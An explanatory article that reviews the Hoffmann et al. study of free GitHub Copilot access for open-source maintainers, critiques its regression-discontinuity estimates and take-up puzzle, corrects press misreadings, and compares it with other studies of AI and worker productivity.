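# How Manuel Hoffmann's GitHub Copilot study was received, and where it stands in research on AI and productivity

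## What did the Copilot study measure, and what did it find?

"Generative AI and the Nature of Work" (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) is an economics working paper about software developers who received free access to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. GitHub, which sells Copilot, runs the largest website for developing open-source software, which anyone may read, use and modify. In the version studied, a developer began typing a function and Copilot suggested the rest. The study found that developers with free access shifted their recorded activity towards coding and did relatively less of the administrative work around it, such as handling bug reports and reviewing other people's changes. The shift went in the same direction in every check the researchers ran. Its size is harder to trust, because only about one in six of the developers who qualified for free access ever used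 Copilot.

### Authors, funding and versions

Manuel Hoffmann was a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard Business School when he wrote the paper. He is now an assistant professor at the University of California, Irvine, according to his profile page at IZA, a network of labour economists. Two of his co-authors, Sam Boysel and Frank Nagle, were also at Harvard. Sida Peng worked for Microsoft, and Kevin Xu for GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Harvard Business School paid for part of the research, and the authors thank GitHub for "financial and administrative support". GitHub also supplied the records of who used Copilot and the ranking that decided who got it free. Neither is public, so nobody can repeat the study without GitHub's help.

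*Generative AI and Distributed Work*, a July 2024 conference draft by Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), first reported the main estimates. Harvard issued the working paper, No. 25-021, in October 2024, and the authors revised it in April 2025 without changing those estimates. In May 2026 Hoffmann listed it on his website as "R&R at Management Science", meaning the journal had asked for revisions but had not yet accepted it.

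### The ranking and the cut-off

Copilot went on general sale on 21 June 2022 at $10 a month, after a free trial. GitHub gave it free to students and to the maintainers of leading open-source projects. To choose the maintainers, GitHub ranked repositories by criteria that it keeps secret and set a cut-off. Anyone allowed to change the code of a repository that made the cut-off could use Copilot free for a year, after which GitHub checked the ranking again. GitHub did not tell maintainers that they qualified, so they found out only if they applied.

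With a cut-off like this, researchers can use a regression discontinuity, a method that compares people just on either side of a line. In GitHub's *Inside the research*, an interview that Xu conducted with two of his co-authors, Boysel explains the method with an invented example. Suppose GitHub ranked a million repositories and gave the top 500,000 free access. The first and last repositories would differ in many ways, but numbers 499,999 and 500,001 would be nearly the same, and chance would have put them on opposite sides of the line. A difference in what their maintainers did afterwards would then be due to Copilot.

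In the study itself, each developer carries the best rank that any of their repositories has reached so far. The authors rescaled the ranking so that the cut-off sits at zero, with free access below it, and kept developers within 100 ranks on either side. They then fitted a straight line to each side and measured the gap between the two lines at zero:

*Activity = β₀ + β₁ · Eligible + β₂ · Rank + β₃ · (Eligible × Rank) + error*

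The gap is β₁. It is an intent-to-treat effect: the average effect of being offered free Copilot, over users and non-users together.

Hoffmann and his co-authors began with a panel of 187,489 developers. From it they selected 50,032 "top developers", who maintained ranked repositories and had not used Copilot during its year of public testing. The main estimates come from the 5,521 of these who fell within 100 ranks of the cut-off, observed weekly from mid-2022 to mid-2023.

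### What counts as coding

The study measured the shares of each developer's activity that went to coding and to project management. Coding covers four kinds of recorded action: creating a repository, copying someone else's ("forking"), opening a pull request, and uploading changes directly ("pushing"). Project management covers most of what a maintainer does with issues, such as labelling, assigning, closing and reopening them, as well as reviewing pull requests and setting up planning boards. Comments, emoji reactions and "stars", which work much like bookmarks, fall outside both categories. Each week's share is the developer's running total of actions in a category divided by their running total of all actions.

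None of this measures time spent working. A push may contain ten minutes' work or two weeks', and closing an issue takes one click, however much work went into solving it. A developer who began uploading the same code in smaller pieces would show a higher coding share without writing more. The data also cover only public repositories, and by the authors' count, 45.5% of Copilot use fell in weeks when the developer had no public activity.

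Hoffmann and his coauthors used a standard model of choice to predict how these shares would change when coding gets easier. A developer divides a fixed capacity ω between coding *c* and project management *m*. Each unit of coding uses *p*<sub>c</sub> of that capacity and each unit of project management uses *p*<sub>m</sub>, so *p*<sub>c</sub>*c* + *p*<sub>m</sub>*m* ≤ ω. Copilot lowers *p*<sub>c</sub>, and coding rises. The theory alone does not determine whether project management rises or falls, because that depends on the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how readily the developer swaps one activity for the other. Project management falls if σ is above 1 and rises if σ is below 1.

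### The estimates

At the cut-off, coding made up 43.4% of the recorded actions of developers without free access, and project management made up 40.2%. Eligibility for free access raised coding's share by 5.4 percentage points (a 12.4% increase) and lowered project management's by 10.0 points (a 24.9% decrease). Hoffmann and his co-authors conclude that the two activities are substitutes.

Project management fell in absolute numbers as well as in share. Eligible developers recorded 68 fewer project-management actions and 94 more coding actions. These must be running totals, since the average developer near the cut-off recorded about 17 actions a week.

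Coding's share of activity rose by less than project management's fell. The category for all other activities grew by 5.6 points, slightly more than coding did, and most of that came from starring repositories, which rose from 3.5% of all actions to about 8%. (The three published changes add up to one point instead of zero, and the paper gives no explanation.) It is not obvious why a tool that completes lines of code would lead people to bookmark more projects, unless it encourages them to look around more.

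Hoffmann and his coauthors think it does. Eligible developers interacted with about 62% more repositories that were new to them, or 44% more after controlling for account age, followers, badges and the developer's share of a project's code. They also used about 19% more programming languages, and the languages they used were associated with 1.4% higher salaries in a survey of developers. The authors later scale that salary difference up to $468 million a year for all eligible maintainers.

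They also argue that Copilot led developers to work more on their own. Pushes account for most of the rise in coding, while forks and pull requests, the usual way of contributing to somebody else's project, fell slightly. Eligible developers asked for fewer reviews and reviewed fewer pull requests, but they closed and merged more issues. The number of distinct collaborators fell by 17 from a baseline of 22, or 79.3%, though the drop is 49.1% with controls. Hoffmann and his coauthors interpret this as developers asking Copilot questions they would once have asked other people. That fits the pattern, but the data didn't include what anyone asked Copilot or the code it produced.

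The effects were larger for developers whom the authors classed as having lower ability, based on four proxies, each split at the median. The contrast was widest for account age. Coding rose by 11.2 points for newer accounts and 2.5 points for older ones, while project management fell by 16.0 and 6.7 points, respectively. The median account was about two years old. Many experienced programmers open a GitHub account late, so account age is a better measure of time on the platform than of skill.

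The effects faded over two years. They peaked in the third quarter after launch, at about 10% for coding and 27% for project management in relative terms, and later settled at around 2.5% and 8%. The coding peak is oddly lower than the 12.4% reported for the first year as a whole. Hoffmann and his coauthors link the fading to GitHub's yearly check, which ended free access for some developers. Copilot was also spreading by other routes. Among the roughly 50,000 top developers, the share who had ever used it rose from 16% after one year to 24% after two.

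### Too few users for so large an effect

Among developers who just missed the eligibility cut-off, 10.0% used Copilot at least once in the first year, by paying or through a trial. Eligibility raised that share by only 6.1 percentage points. It added about seven days of use per developer over the year, on top of a baseline of two.

Economists commonly divide an intent-to-treat effect by the change in take-up to estimate the effect on people who became users because of the offer. Doing this with the figures in the paper's tables gives impossible results. A fall of 10.0 points divided by 0.061 is a fall of 164 points per additional user, but a share cannot fall by more than 100 points. The same calculation for collaborators gives a loss of about 280 per additional user, from a baseline of 22. Hoffmann and colleagues say their own estimates for these users are "substantially higher" than the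 intent-to-treat effects, but they give no figures.

A more generous version spreads the effect over everybody on the eligible side who used Copilot, including those who would have used it anyway. That is about 16% of developers, and the fall comes to 62 points each, still more than the 40.2 that the average developer had to lose. Sampling error does not rescue the estimate either. At the top of its 95% confidence interval, eligibility raised take-up by about 10.6 points, which would mean a fall of 94 points per additional user. For the numbers to fit, free access would have had to bring in at least a quarter of all developers near the cut-off, and each of them would have had to give up project management altogether. (The paper's take-up and activity estimates use slightly different samples, but not different enough to close a gap of this size.)

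So something other than Copilot's direct effect on its recorded users must have contributed to the result. Unrecorded use may be one factor. The authors note that their data miss people who had Copilot through an employer's licence, and they argue that the true rise in take-up was therefore larger. But employers could not buy licences until February 2023, eight months into the period. Licences also did not depend on a repository's rank, and developers without free access had more reason to ask their employer for one, so counting these users would, if anything, shrink the gap in take-up at the cut-off.

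Spillovers are more plausible. GitHub granted access by repository, so the maintainers of one project usually qualified together. If one of them used Copilot, solved problems alone and stopped requesting reviews, the others would have had fewer reviews to do, and their project-management share would have fallen even though they didn't use Copilot themselves. That would be a real effect of Copilot, but not on the user's own habits. It is unclear whether spillovers could be large enough, since five in six eligible developers didn't use Copilot.

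The remaining possibility is that developers on the two sides of the cut-off differed for reasons unrelated to Copilot.

### Were the two sides alike?

The study gives good reasons to think that developers just above and just below the cut-off were comparable. Developers knew neither the formula nor the cut-off, so they could hardly have arranged to cross it, and a statistical test found no bunching on the favourable side. Four measured traits (account age, followers, badges and share of a project's code) showed no significant jump at the cut-off. In the interview for GitHub, Boysel said the researchers could be "certain" that only access to Copilot drove the changes.

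That claim is too strong. The data on traits run from January 2021 to June 2023, so they include a year in which Copilot was already on sale. Elsewhere in the paper, Hoffmann and his coauthors use the weekly data to report increases in two of the same traits, which they present as benefits of Copilot. Eligible developers had 1.8 more badges, from a baseline of 6.2, and their share of project code was 7.6 percentage points higher, from a baseline of 10.4%. Both increases lie outside the confidence intervals of the earlier check, which found almost no difference, and the paper does not reconcile the two sets of results.

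The alternative estimates also vary more than one would like.

| Estimate | Coding (points) | Project management (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, within 100 ranks | +5.4 | −10.0 |
| With controls for developer traits | +4.1 | −8.9 |
| Curved instead of straight lines | +5.1 | −11.4 |
| Within about 50 ranks | +4.3 | −10.0 |
| Within 35 to 38 ranks | +2.3 | −5.1 |
| Matching similar developers across the cut-off | +3.8 | −9.9 |
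| Before and after launch, at the cut-off | +3.2 | −3.3 |
| Students against non-students, before and after | +1.0 | −1.3 |

The estimated effects all have the same sign, but they are about half as large close to the cutoff, where people should be most alike and a regression discontinuity is most convincing.

The before-and-after comparison is the most direct test of whether the two sides already differed. Hoffmann and his co-authors compared developers who qualified in the first week with developers who never qualified that year, and measured how much the gap between them changed from the year before launch to the year after. This removes any constant difference between the groups. By this measure, project management fell by 3.3 points, a third of the main estimate. The samples differ (the baseline for project management here is 22.7%), and leaving out everyone who qualified later may skew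 the comparison group towards projects in decline. Even so, a good part of the 10-point gap most likely existed before anyone could buy Copilot. The smaller figure does not quite solve the problem of take-up either. If eligibility added the same 6.1 points of users in this sample, a fall of 3.3 points would still mean 54 points per additional user.

The students in the last row were a separate group that excluded maintainers. They also had free access, and their activity moved in the same direction by about a point.

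The main estimates have standard errors of about 0.2 points, which are small because the sample contains 269,546 developer-weeks. The paper describes the errors as robust but doesn't mention clustering, the usual adjustment when many observations come from the same person or project. Clustering matters a good deal here because each share is a running total that barely changes from one week to the next. If a developer's 49 or so weeks carried no more information than a single week, the standard errors would be about seven times larger. The main estimates would still be nearly four standard errors from zero for coding and about seven for project management, but the narrowest estimate for coding, 2.3 points, would no longer be distinguishable from zero. Correlation between maintainers of the same repository would increase the standard errors further.

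## How did the press and business schools report the study?

Most accounts of the study correctly reported that developers offered free Copilot did relatively more coding and less project management. They were less reliable on the numbers, and they either omitted or misstated how few developers used Copilot. The authors did much of the publicity themselves, and two of them drew different conclusions from the paper. Manuel Hoffmann predicted that companies would need less middle management, while Frank Nagle urged them to keep hiring junior staff.

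### From GitHub's blog to the layoffs debate

An early account of the study was Xu's interview with Hoffmann and Boysel for GitHub's blog. Hoffmann said it isn't enough to compare people who use Copilot with people who don't, because those who already upload a lot of code may be the ones who choose to use it. Boysel questioned the common view that AI will replace entry-level tasks. He thought AI could lower barriers to entry, though he wanted policymakers to watch who benefits.

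In March 2025 the education writer Michael Horn presented the study as good news for managers. In *Can AI help employees love their jobs again?* (Horn, 2025), a column first published by Forbes, he advised workers at every level to give AI the tasks that drain them. He quoted none of the study's authors but told readers that one worked for GitHub and another for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

Harvard Business Review's *How AI Is Redefining Managerial Roles* (July–August 2025) argued that AI would let companies employ fewer middle managers. It quoted Hoffmann, calling him a Harvard Business School professor although he had been a postdoctoral researcher there, and didn't mention his co-authors from Microsoft and GitHub. A companion interview featured Edwige Sacco, head of workforce innovation at the consulting firm KPMG, and the library database EBSCO lists the whole article under Sacco (2025).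 The message soon reached a regional business paper, where Duchmann (2025) wrote on 30 June, in *Less managing and more doing*, that AI was "already letting individual contributors do work once reserved for middle managers".

The authors published the study as a draft for comment in Harvard Business School's working paper series, which is separate from Harvard Business Review. The school's research news site, Working Knowledge, does not seem to have covered the study.

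Nagle had moved from Harvard to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, a research centre, summarised Hoffmann and colleagues' study in a 2025 research brief, where it quoted nobody and described the effect as "likely to generalize to other occupations". On 19 November 2025, Nagle made his own case to employers in a Fortune article, *Our research shows it’s a profound strategic error to cut entry-level jobs* (Nagle, 2025).

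Two later MIT articles quoted Nagle at length. Eastwood's *Generative AI changes how employees spend their time*, written for the MIT Sloan School of Management, reported Nagle's worry about a "retreat away from teamwork". LaMontagne's *Beyond Productivity* drew on a lunchtime seminar Nagle gave.

By 2026 the study had become part of the debate over AI and layoffs. Peter Krass, writing for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, cited it to argue against job cuts at Oracle, Meta and Cisco. In Entrepreneur's *AI Is Letting Companies Cut Entry-Level Jobs*, Nagle called cutting junior staff in the name of AI a "critical strategic mistake".

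GitHub, Harvard Business Review, Fortune, MIT and Entrepreneur all published accounts of the study without asking an economist outside the author team to assess it. Harvard Business Review came closest to an outside view with Sacco, but she talked about KPMG and didn't assess the research.

### Checking the numbers

| Account | Claim | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard Business Review | Half of 50,032 developers used Copilot | 16% used it in the first year, and 24% of a slightly larger group within two years |
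| Harvard Business Review | Copilot is open source | GitHub sells Copilot; the developers worked on open-source projects |
| Harvard Business Review | The researchers observed 2.4 million actions | 2.4 million developer-weeks, containing about 62 million actions |
| Harvard Business Review and the MIT brief | Coding rose by about 5% and project management fell by 10% | 5.4 and 10.0 percentage points, or 12.4% and 24.9% |
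| The MIT brief and LaMontagne | More than 187,000 developers were using Copilot | 187,489 developers in the starting panel, including non-users |
| Eastwood | Developers spent 44% of their time coding at the outset | 44% of recorded actions, averaged over the year after launch |
| Eastwood | Collaboration fell by nearly 80% | 79.3%, or 49.1% with controls |

The error about how many developers used Copilot matters most, because it kept readers of Harvard Business Review from noticing the study's main puzzle, which is the size of the effect. About one in six developers used Copilot, and use differed by only six points at the cut-off. A large change in the average developer's activity would be easy to believe if half of them had used it. The MIT brief, LaMontagne and Krass implied that all 187,000 developers used Copilot, while Eastwood, GitHub and Entrepreneur didn't say what share did.

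Harvard Business Review and the MIT brief understated the published estimate by confusing percentage points with percentages. A 10% fall from a share of 40.2% would be only four points. Eastwood and LaMontagne both gave the relative changes correctly. LaMontagne described them as changes in the share of tasks, but Eastwood described them as changes in the share of working time, which the study did not measure. LaMontagne reported that Nagle was planning more research into the time developers spend on each task.

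Hoffmann and colleagues counted the distinct people active in the repositories where a developer worked, so the "nearly 80%" fall that Eastwood reported does not mean that developers talked to their colleagues 80% less. The count would fall if a developer moved from a large project to a small one, even if the developer never turned down a conversation. The researchers interpret the fall partly as a move to smaller projects.

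Eastwood also wrote that the findings suggest Copilot helped developers produce "more accurate code", which then needed less review. The researchers never saw the code. They measured quality indirectly, for example by how often other people's projects accepted a developer's pull requests. That rate was 76.5% without free access and 3.6 percentage points higher with it, or 1.4 points higher with controls. Repositories that qualified had 14% fewer recorded critical security flaws, or 34% fewer with controls. None of this suggests that quality fell, but a project can accept faulty code, and flaws can go unreported. The comparisons also depend on the same cut-off as the main results, so the same doubts apply about whether the groups on either side were alike.

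The MIT brief went further than the paper by presenting the authors' rough figure of $468 million a year as a possible rise in developers' "combined annual income". The authors based the figure on typical salaries for programming languages, not on anyone's observed pay. The brief also left out that they subtracted $120 per person for a year of Copilot from $1,683 before multiplying by 300,000 developers. Without that subtraction, the total would be $505 million. In the interview for GitHub, Boysel cautioned that salaries for a language could change if many more people learned it, but the brief did not mention this.

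Eastwood presented the 12.4% and 24.9% figures as changes from before Copilot's launch to after it, but they come from comparing developers on either side of the cut-off during the same period.

GitHub explained the method much better, using an example that readers with no training in statistics could follow. It also let Hoffmann name the lack of data from private repositories as a limitation. But its chart captions described the results as effects on maintainers "who use" Copilot, when the charts showed the average effect of being offered it.

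### Copilot wrote code, not meeting schedules

A more important misunderstanding is about what the AI did. Nagle wrote in Fortune that his research showed that generative AI "excels at absorbing the administrative tasks that bog down employees". Horn suggested using it for data entry, scheduling and routine emails, and Harvard Business Review advised companies to list their managers' tasks and decide which to automate.

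Copilot completed code but did none of the developers' administrative work. During the main period of the study it had no chat function, so developers had to start writing code to get a suggestion. Hoffmann and colleagues explain the fall in project management as a side effect of coding becoming easier. In their account, developers coded more, and some problems that they would once have raised with other people never reached the project's issue list. Nagle gave much the same explanation at the seminar that LaMontagne covered, saying that people do more of their core work when it gets easier.

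The difference matters to a company deciding what to buy, because the study is evidence that a coding tool can draw people towards coding, not that AI can take over a manager's scheduling or reviewing. Hoffmann told GitHub that AI encourages whichever activity it makes easier. By that reasoning, a tool that made coordination easier might lead to more of it.

Copilot's lack of a chat function in the first year of the study also weakens a popular explanation for the fall in collaboration. Nagle's Fortune article described workers sending a chatbot the quick questions they once asked a colleague, and LaMontagne described the developers in the study in similar terms. People may well use AI this way now, but in that first year developers could ask Copilot such a question only by writing code, or perhaps a comment in the code, and waiting for a suggestion.

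### Hoffmann's case for flatter hierarchies

Hoffmann told Harvard Business Review that companies using generative AI would become more agile, and that this "will lead to the flattening of corporate hierarchies". He reasoned that employees who can solve problems with AI ask managers and colleagues fewer questions, so the company needs less supervision and coordination. The magazine added that he and his co-authors expected companies to have fewer middle managers but not to eliminate them.

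The paper was more careful. In the October 2024 abstract, Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that AI could "potentially flatten organizational hierarchies". Their 2025 revision kept that wording, and when they suggested that managers might return to hands-on work, they added that they had "not shown it directly".

Hoffmann and his coauthors could not have shown with these data that companies need fewer managers. A maintainer both writes code and runs a project, and the records contain no bosses, reporting lines or management jobs that a company might cut. The closest evidence comes from developers who used a company email address for their contributions. Among them, eligibility for free Copilot raised coding's share of their activity by 6.8 percentage points and lowered project management's share by 9.5, much as it did for everyone else. That gives some reason to think that employees respond to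 Copilot as volunteers do, at least on public projects.

Harvard Business Review also wrote that AI was helping ordinary staff "take on tasks once done by managers". The study found the opposite, since developers with free access did less managerial work. The description better fits Sacco's interview, in which she said that junior consultants at KPMG could now research a client in three hours instead of five, and that the best of them used the spare time to do things a middle manager does. Both changes could flatten a hierarchy, but they are different, so the KPMG example does not support the Copilot result.

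### Nagle's case for junior staff

Nagle wrote in Fortune that a company whose staff save time with AI can invest that time in new work or cut jobs to save money. Many companies were choosing to cut entry-level jobs, which he called a "profound strategic error." He argued that junior employees become the next generation of managers and bring new ideas, and that a company that keeps hiring while its rivals stop can pick the best people. He also argued that the least experienced workers gain most from AI.

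Only the last of Nagle's reasons draws on the Copilot study. The others may be good, but the paper contains no evidence on hiring or on the long-term value of junior employees. The phrase "profound strategic error" does not appear in the paper.

The study's evidence on inexperienced workers is also weaker than the coverage suggests. The larger shifts were among maintainers whom the authors classed as "low ability" by measures such as account age. These developers were described as "individuals with lower experience" in Fortune and "junior people" in Entrepreneur, and Krass's article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy used the finding to support a warning against replacing "low-level workers". But "low ability" did not mean beginner, because even these maintainers had already earned the right to change a project's code directly, which few people starting their first programming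 job have done. The study also did not measure how much useful work anyone produced, so a larger shift towards coding does not necessarily mean a larger benefit.

Harvard Business Review attributed the larger effect partly to less skilled developers being more likely to code and less likely to manage projects. Among developers without free access, the reverse was true. Those with newer accounts devoted 43.4% of their actions to project management, against 35.5% for those with older accounts, so they had more room to reduce it.

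Nagle told Entrepreneur that the shift was "three to five times" as large for junior people. In the paper, the rise in coding was 4.5 times as large for newer accounts as for older ones, and 2.9 times as large for developers with a smaller share of their projects' code. It was only about twice as large for developers with fewer followers or badges. The fall in project management was 1.8 to 2.6 times as large for junior developers on all four measures.

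Nagle's advice and Hoffmann's are compatible, since a company could cut management jobs and keep hiring graduates. Krass and LaMontagne each included both messages in a single article. But Hoffmann and Nagle view the fall in collaboration differently. Hoffmann told Harvard Business Review that AI can sometimes replace a manager or mentor, and he treated this as a saving. Nagle wanted companies to pair junior employees with experienced colleagues, and expected AI to give the senior staff more time for mentoring. In the study, developers with free access to Copilot worked with fewer people, so companies that want more mentoring would probably have to arrange it themselves.

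## Do studies of other workers and tools find the same?

Most studies of AI coding assistants find that people produce more code with them. Findings differ on the Copilot study's other result, a fall in project management. Two studies of open-source projects found that delays or reviewing increased instead. Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers compared different groups and measured different things. Outside software, a large trial with office workers found that AI saved them time but didn't change their mix of tasks.

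### How far the open-source sample reaches

Hoffmann and colleagues studied maintainers of some of the most popular projects on GitHub, who are unusually likely to drop administrative work when they get the chance. Strangers send them bug reports and requests, and survey evidence that the paper cites suggests that maintainers feel overburdened by this and would rather write code. Many are volunteers, so no manager stops them from leaving a bug report unanswered, whereas employed programmers usually have less freedom.

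The tool was also limited to completing code, and it ran on a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, a generation before GPT-4. A tool that reviews code or answers bug reports could shift the balance in another direction.

The study has no data on private work. Because nearly half of Copilot use fell in weeks with no public activity, Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that very active programmers do about half their work in private. They suggest doubling their estimates to cover it, provided that private work changes in a similar way. Doubling may make sense for the number of actions, but not for shares. If coding's share rises by 5.4 percentage points in both public and private work, it rises by 5.4 points overall.

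To argue that their results hold for other people and settings, the authors rely mainly on developers with company email addresses, who account for about 11% of the observations and responded much as everyone else did. Among these developers, the rise in coding was about one point larger and the fall in project management about two points smaller. The authors conclude that their results "likely hold within firms".

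But these employees were still contributing to public projects, where outsiders can report bugs and propose changes. On an employer's private code, a manager may decide who fixes which bug, and company rules may require a colleague to approve every change. So the comparison provides little evidence about the rest of their working week.

### Faster work is not a different division of work

The best-known Copilot experiment finished the day before the tool went on general sale. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, recruited 95 freelance programmers and asked them to write a simple web server in JavaScript. (Sida Peng is also one of Hoffmann's co-authors.) The researchers gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random, and paid everyone more for finishing sooner, from $20 up to $160. Thirty-five people in each group completed the task. Those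 with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it. Because the groups were small, the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 21% to 89%.

The freelancers only had to code, with no bug reports to answer or colleagues' work to review, so the experiment couldn't show whether Copilot changes how people divide their time between tasks. It supports the first step of Hoffmann's model, in which Copilot makes coding faster, but not the next step, in which developers decide how to use the time they save. They might write more code, catch up on bug reports or stop work early.

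In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. Agents received it at different times, so the researchers could account for changes that affected everyone by comparing agents who had it with those still waiting. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average (14% in the 2023 draft). Novices gained most, while the most experienced agents gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly.

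The customer-support study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond only partly matches Hoffmann's finding that Copilot had larger effects on "low ability" developers. It found that novices got more done, whereas Hoffmann and his co-authors found that these developers changed their activities more. Hoffmann's team offers two possible reasons. AI trained on good code may help weaker developers more, or weaker developers may find it harder to juggle coding and management and so be quicker to swap one for the other. The customer-support results make the first reason more plausible, but the Copilot data can't show which is right, because either would produce a larger shift. If the second is right, weaker developers could have changed their habits most without benefiting more than anyone else.

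### Developers and office workers in companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), since published in Management Science, provides the closest workplace evidence. It combines experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company randomly chose who would get Copilot, or get it first. Developers who used it completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt Copilot and gained more from it.

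Cui and colleagues got this figure by dividing the effect of being offered Copilot by the difference in use between the two groups. Essentially the same calculation gives impossible results with Hoffmann's data, but it works better here because the offer changed use much more. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, but reminder emails later raised this to 42.5%. Almost nobody in the comparison group had Copilot until the experiment ended.

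The experiments didn't measure project management, but they give a reason to doubt that it declines at companies. A pull request at these companies leads to a review, often by a more senior developer, so 26% more pull requests probably meant more reviewing. Hoffmann's maintainers could avoid review by uploading changes directly, as they did for most of their extra coding. An employee who needs a colleague's approval for each change can't become more independent in the same way.

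Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, followed 16,223 engineers at Microsoft for 43 weeks. Engineers completed more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot more, even when they spent the same amount of time coding, though the gains shrank at high levels of use. Heilman and colleagues held coding time constant because people may use Copilot most in weeks when they are busy anyway. This is sensible, but the estimate leaves out any gains from engineers spending more of the week coding because of Copilot, which is the change Hoffmann was looking for.

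The largest test outside software was a six-month randomised trial with 7,137 office workers at 66 firms. Half of them got an AI tool built into the programs they already used for email, meetings and writing. In the second half of the trial, the workers who used the tool (80% of those who had it) spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular hours. Their time in meetings did not change significantly, and the researchers detected no change in the number or mix of their tasks.

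The trial fits the idea that AI first changes work that people control themselves, since people can get through their own email faster without anyone's agreement but can't shorten a meeting alone. It doesn't support Hoffmann's finding of more independent work, because the workers spent about as much time in meetings as before. It also counts against the claim in MIT's research brief that the Copilot result is likely to generalise to other occupations. However, Copilot helped developers with their core work, while the office tool helped mostly with communication.

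The email result also complicates Hoffmann's view that AI encourages whichever activity it makes easier, because email got easier and people spent less time on it. But they may have sent just as many messages, in which case a study that counted actions, as Hoffmann's did, would have found no change.

### Why other open-source studies found more coordination

Three other studies looked at Copilot's effect on open-source projects:

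- Song, Agarwal and Wen (2024), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, used GitHub's private records to compare projects whose developers used Copilot with projects where nobody did.
- Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied projects owned by Microsoft. They compared projects in programming languages that Copilot officially supported with projects in other languages, before and after its test release in June 2021.
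- Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation*, made a similar comparison between pairs of languages, matching Python with R and Rust with Haskell.

| Study | Coding | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Share of maintainers' actions up 5.4 points | Project management's share down 10.0 points |
| Song and colleagues | Contributions per project up 5.9% | Time to integrate contributions up 8%, with more discussion |
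| Xu and colleagues | Core developers' code changes down 19%; those of the least active contributors up 43.5% | Core developers' reviewing up 6.5% |
| Yeverechyahu and colleagues | Code changes up 37% in Python and 54% in Rust | Not a main outcome |

The study by Xu and colleagues conflicts most sharply with Hoffmann's. They found that experienced developers coded less and reviewed more. They argue that Copilot made it easier for occasional contributors to submit code, some of it poor, which experienced developers then had to check. Proposed changes needed 2.4% more revision than before.

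Both results could be true. By the time of Hoffmann's study, anyone could buy Copilot, so maintainers on both sides of the eligibility cut-off could receive code that outsiders had written with AI. Hoffmann's method measures only the difference between the two sides, so an equal increase in reviewing on both would cancel out. Project management could therefore have grown for maintainers in general while free access reduced it for those who qualified. This seems the most convincing way to reconcile the studies, though neither tests it.

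The studies also define experienced developers differently, but this explains less of the difference in their results. Xu and colleagues used past activity to separate core developers from occasional ones. Everyone in Hoffmann's main sample could change a project's code directly, though some had written very little of it. But even in the half of the sample who had written larger shares of their projects' code, Hoffmann found that coding rose by 2.1 points and project management fell by 5.4.

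Xu and colleagues also inferred who was exposed to Copilot from the programming language, without observing who used it. If projects in the supported languages were changing for other reasons, they could have wrongly attributed those changes to Copilot. The study by Yeverechyahu and colleagues has the same weakness, and the increases of 37% and 54% it reports are much larger than the 5.9% that Song and colleagues found in projects known to use Copilot. The samples and measures differ, but one would expect a larger effect in projects known to use the tool.

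Song and colleagues disagree with Xu and colleagues about experienced developers. Song's team found that core developers' contributions grew more than those of peripheral developers, who contribute irregularly and can't change the code directly. Their evidence on this point seems stronger because they observed Copilot use. But projects where people adopted Copilot may have been growing for other reasons, and they used several alternative methods to try to rule these out.

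The 8% increase in coordination time does not necessarily conflict with Hoffmann's result, because it measures how long a project takes to integrate a contribution, and a proposal can wait longer without anyone working harder. The increase in discussion is harder to reconcile. Hoffmann's definition of project management excludes comments, but Hoffmann and colleagues report in a footnote that developers with free access commented "substantially less". Perhaps these maintainers moved to smaller, quieter projects while discussion on the larger ones grew, which would fit the drop in their number of collaborators. Nobody has tracked the same people and projects together to test this.

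Yeverechyahu and colleagues found that Copilot increased maintenance more than new features. This doesn't contradict Hoffmann's study, because they use "maintenance" for changes such as fixing bugs and tidying code, and Hoffmann's study counts uploading such changes as coding.

### Experienced developers and newer tools

A trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, challenges the more basic assumption that AI makes coding easier for experienced maintainers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks on mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, mostly using the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models. Afterwards they believed that AI had made them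 20% faster.

With so few developers, the exact result depends on the statistical method. METR's confidence interval ran from 1.6% to 39% slower. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reanalysis, gives an interval that just includes zero. In the same reanalysis, developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes fixing their code after review when they could use AI and 9.7 minutes when they couldn't. This difference fits the complaint about poor code but could be due to chance.

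In Hoffmann's model, experienced developers have no reason to move towards coding if AI slows them down. But people choose tasks according to how easy they expect them to be, and METR's developers thought AI was helping. A maintainer with the same belief might code more even without becoming faster. METR's trial couldn't detect such a shift, because it set task by task whether developers could use AI and measured how long the work took. Hoffmann's results by account age are also compatible with METR's, since coding rose much less among maintainers with older accounts.

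The slowdown result is also out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits an estimated 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) considers these data unreliable because many developers, probably including those whom AI helps most, refused to take part if it meant working without AI. METR said that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much (quoted in birchtree.me's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

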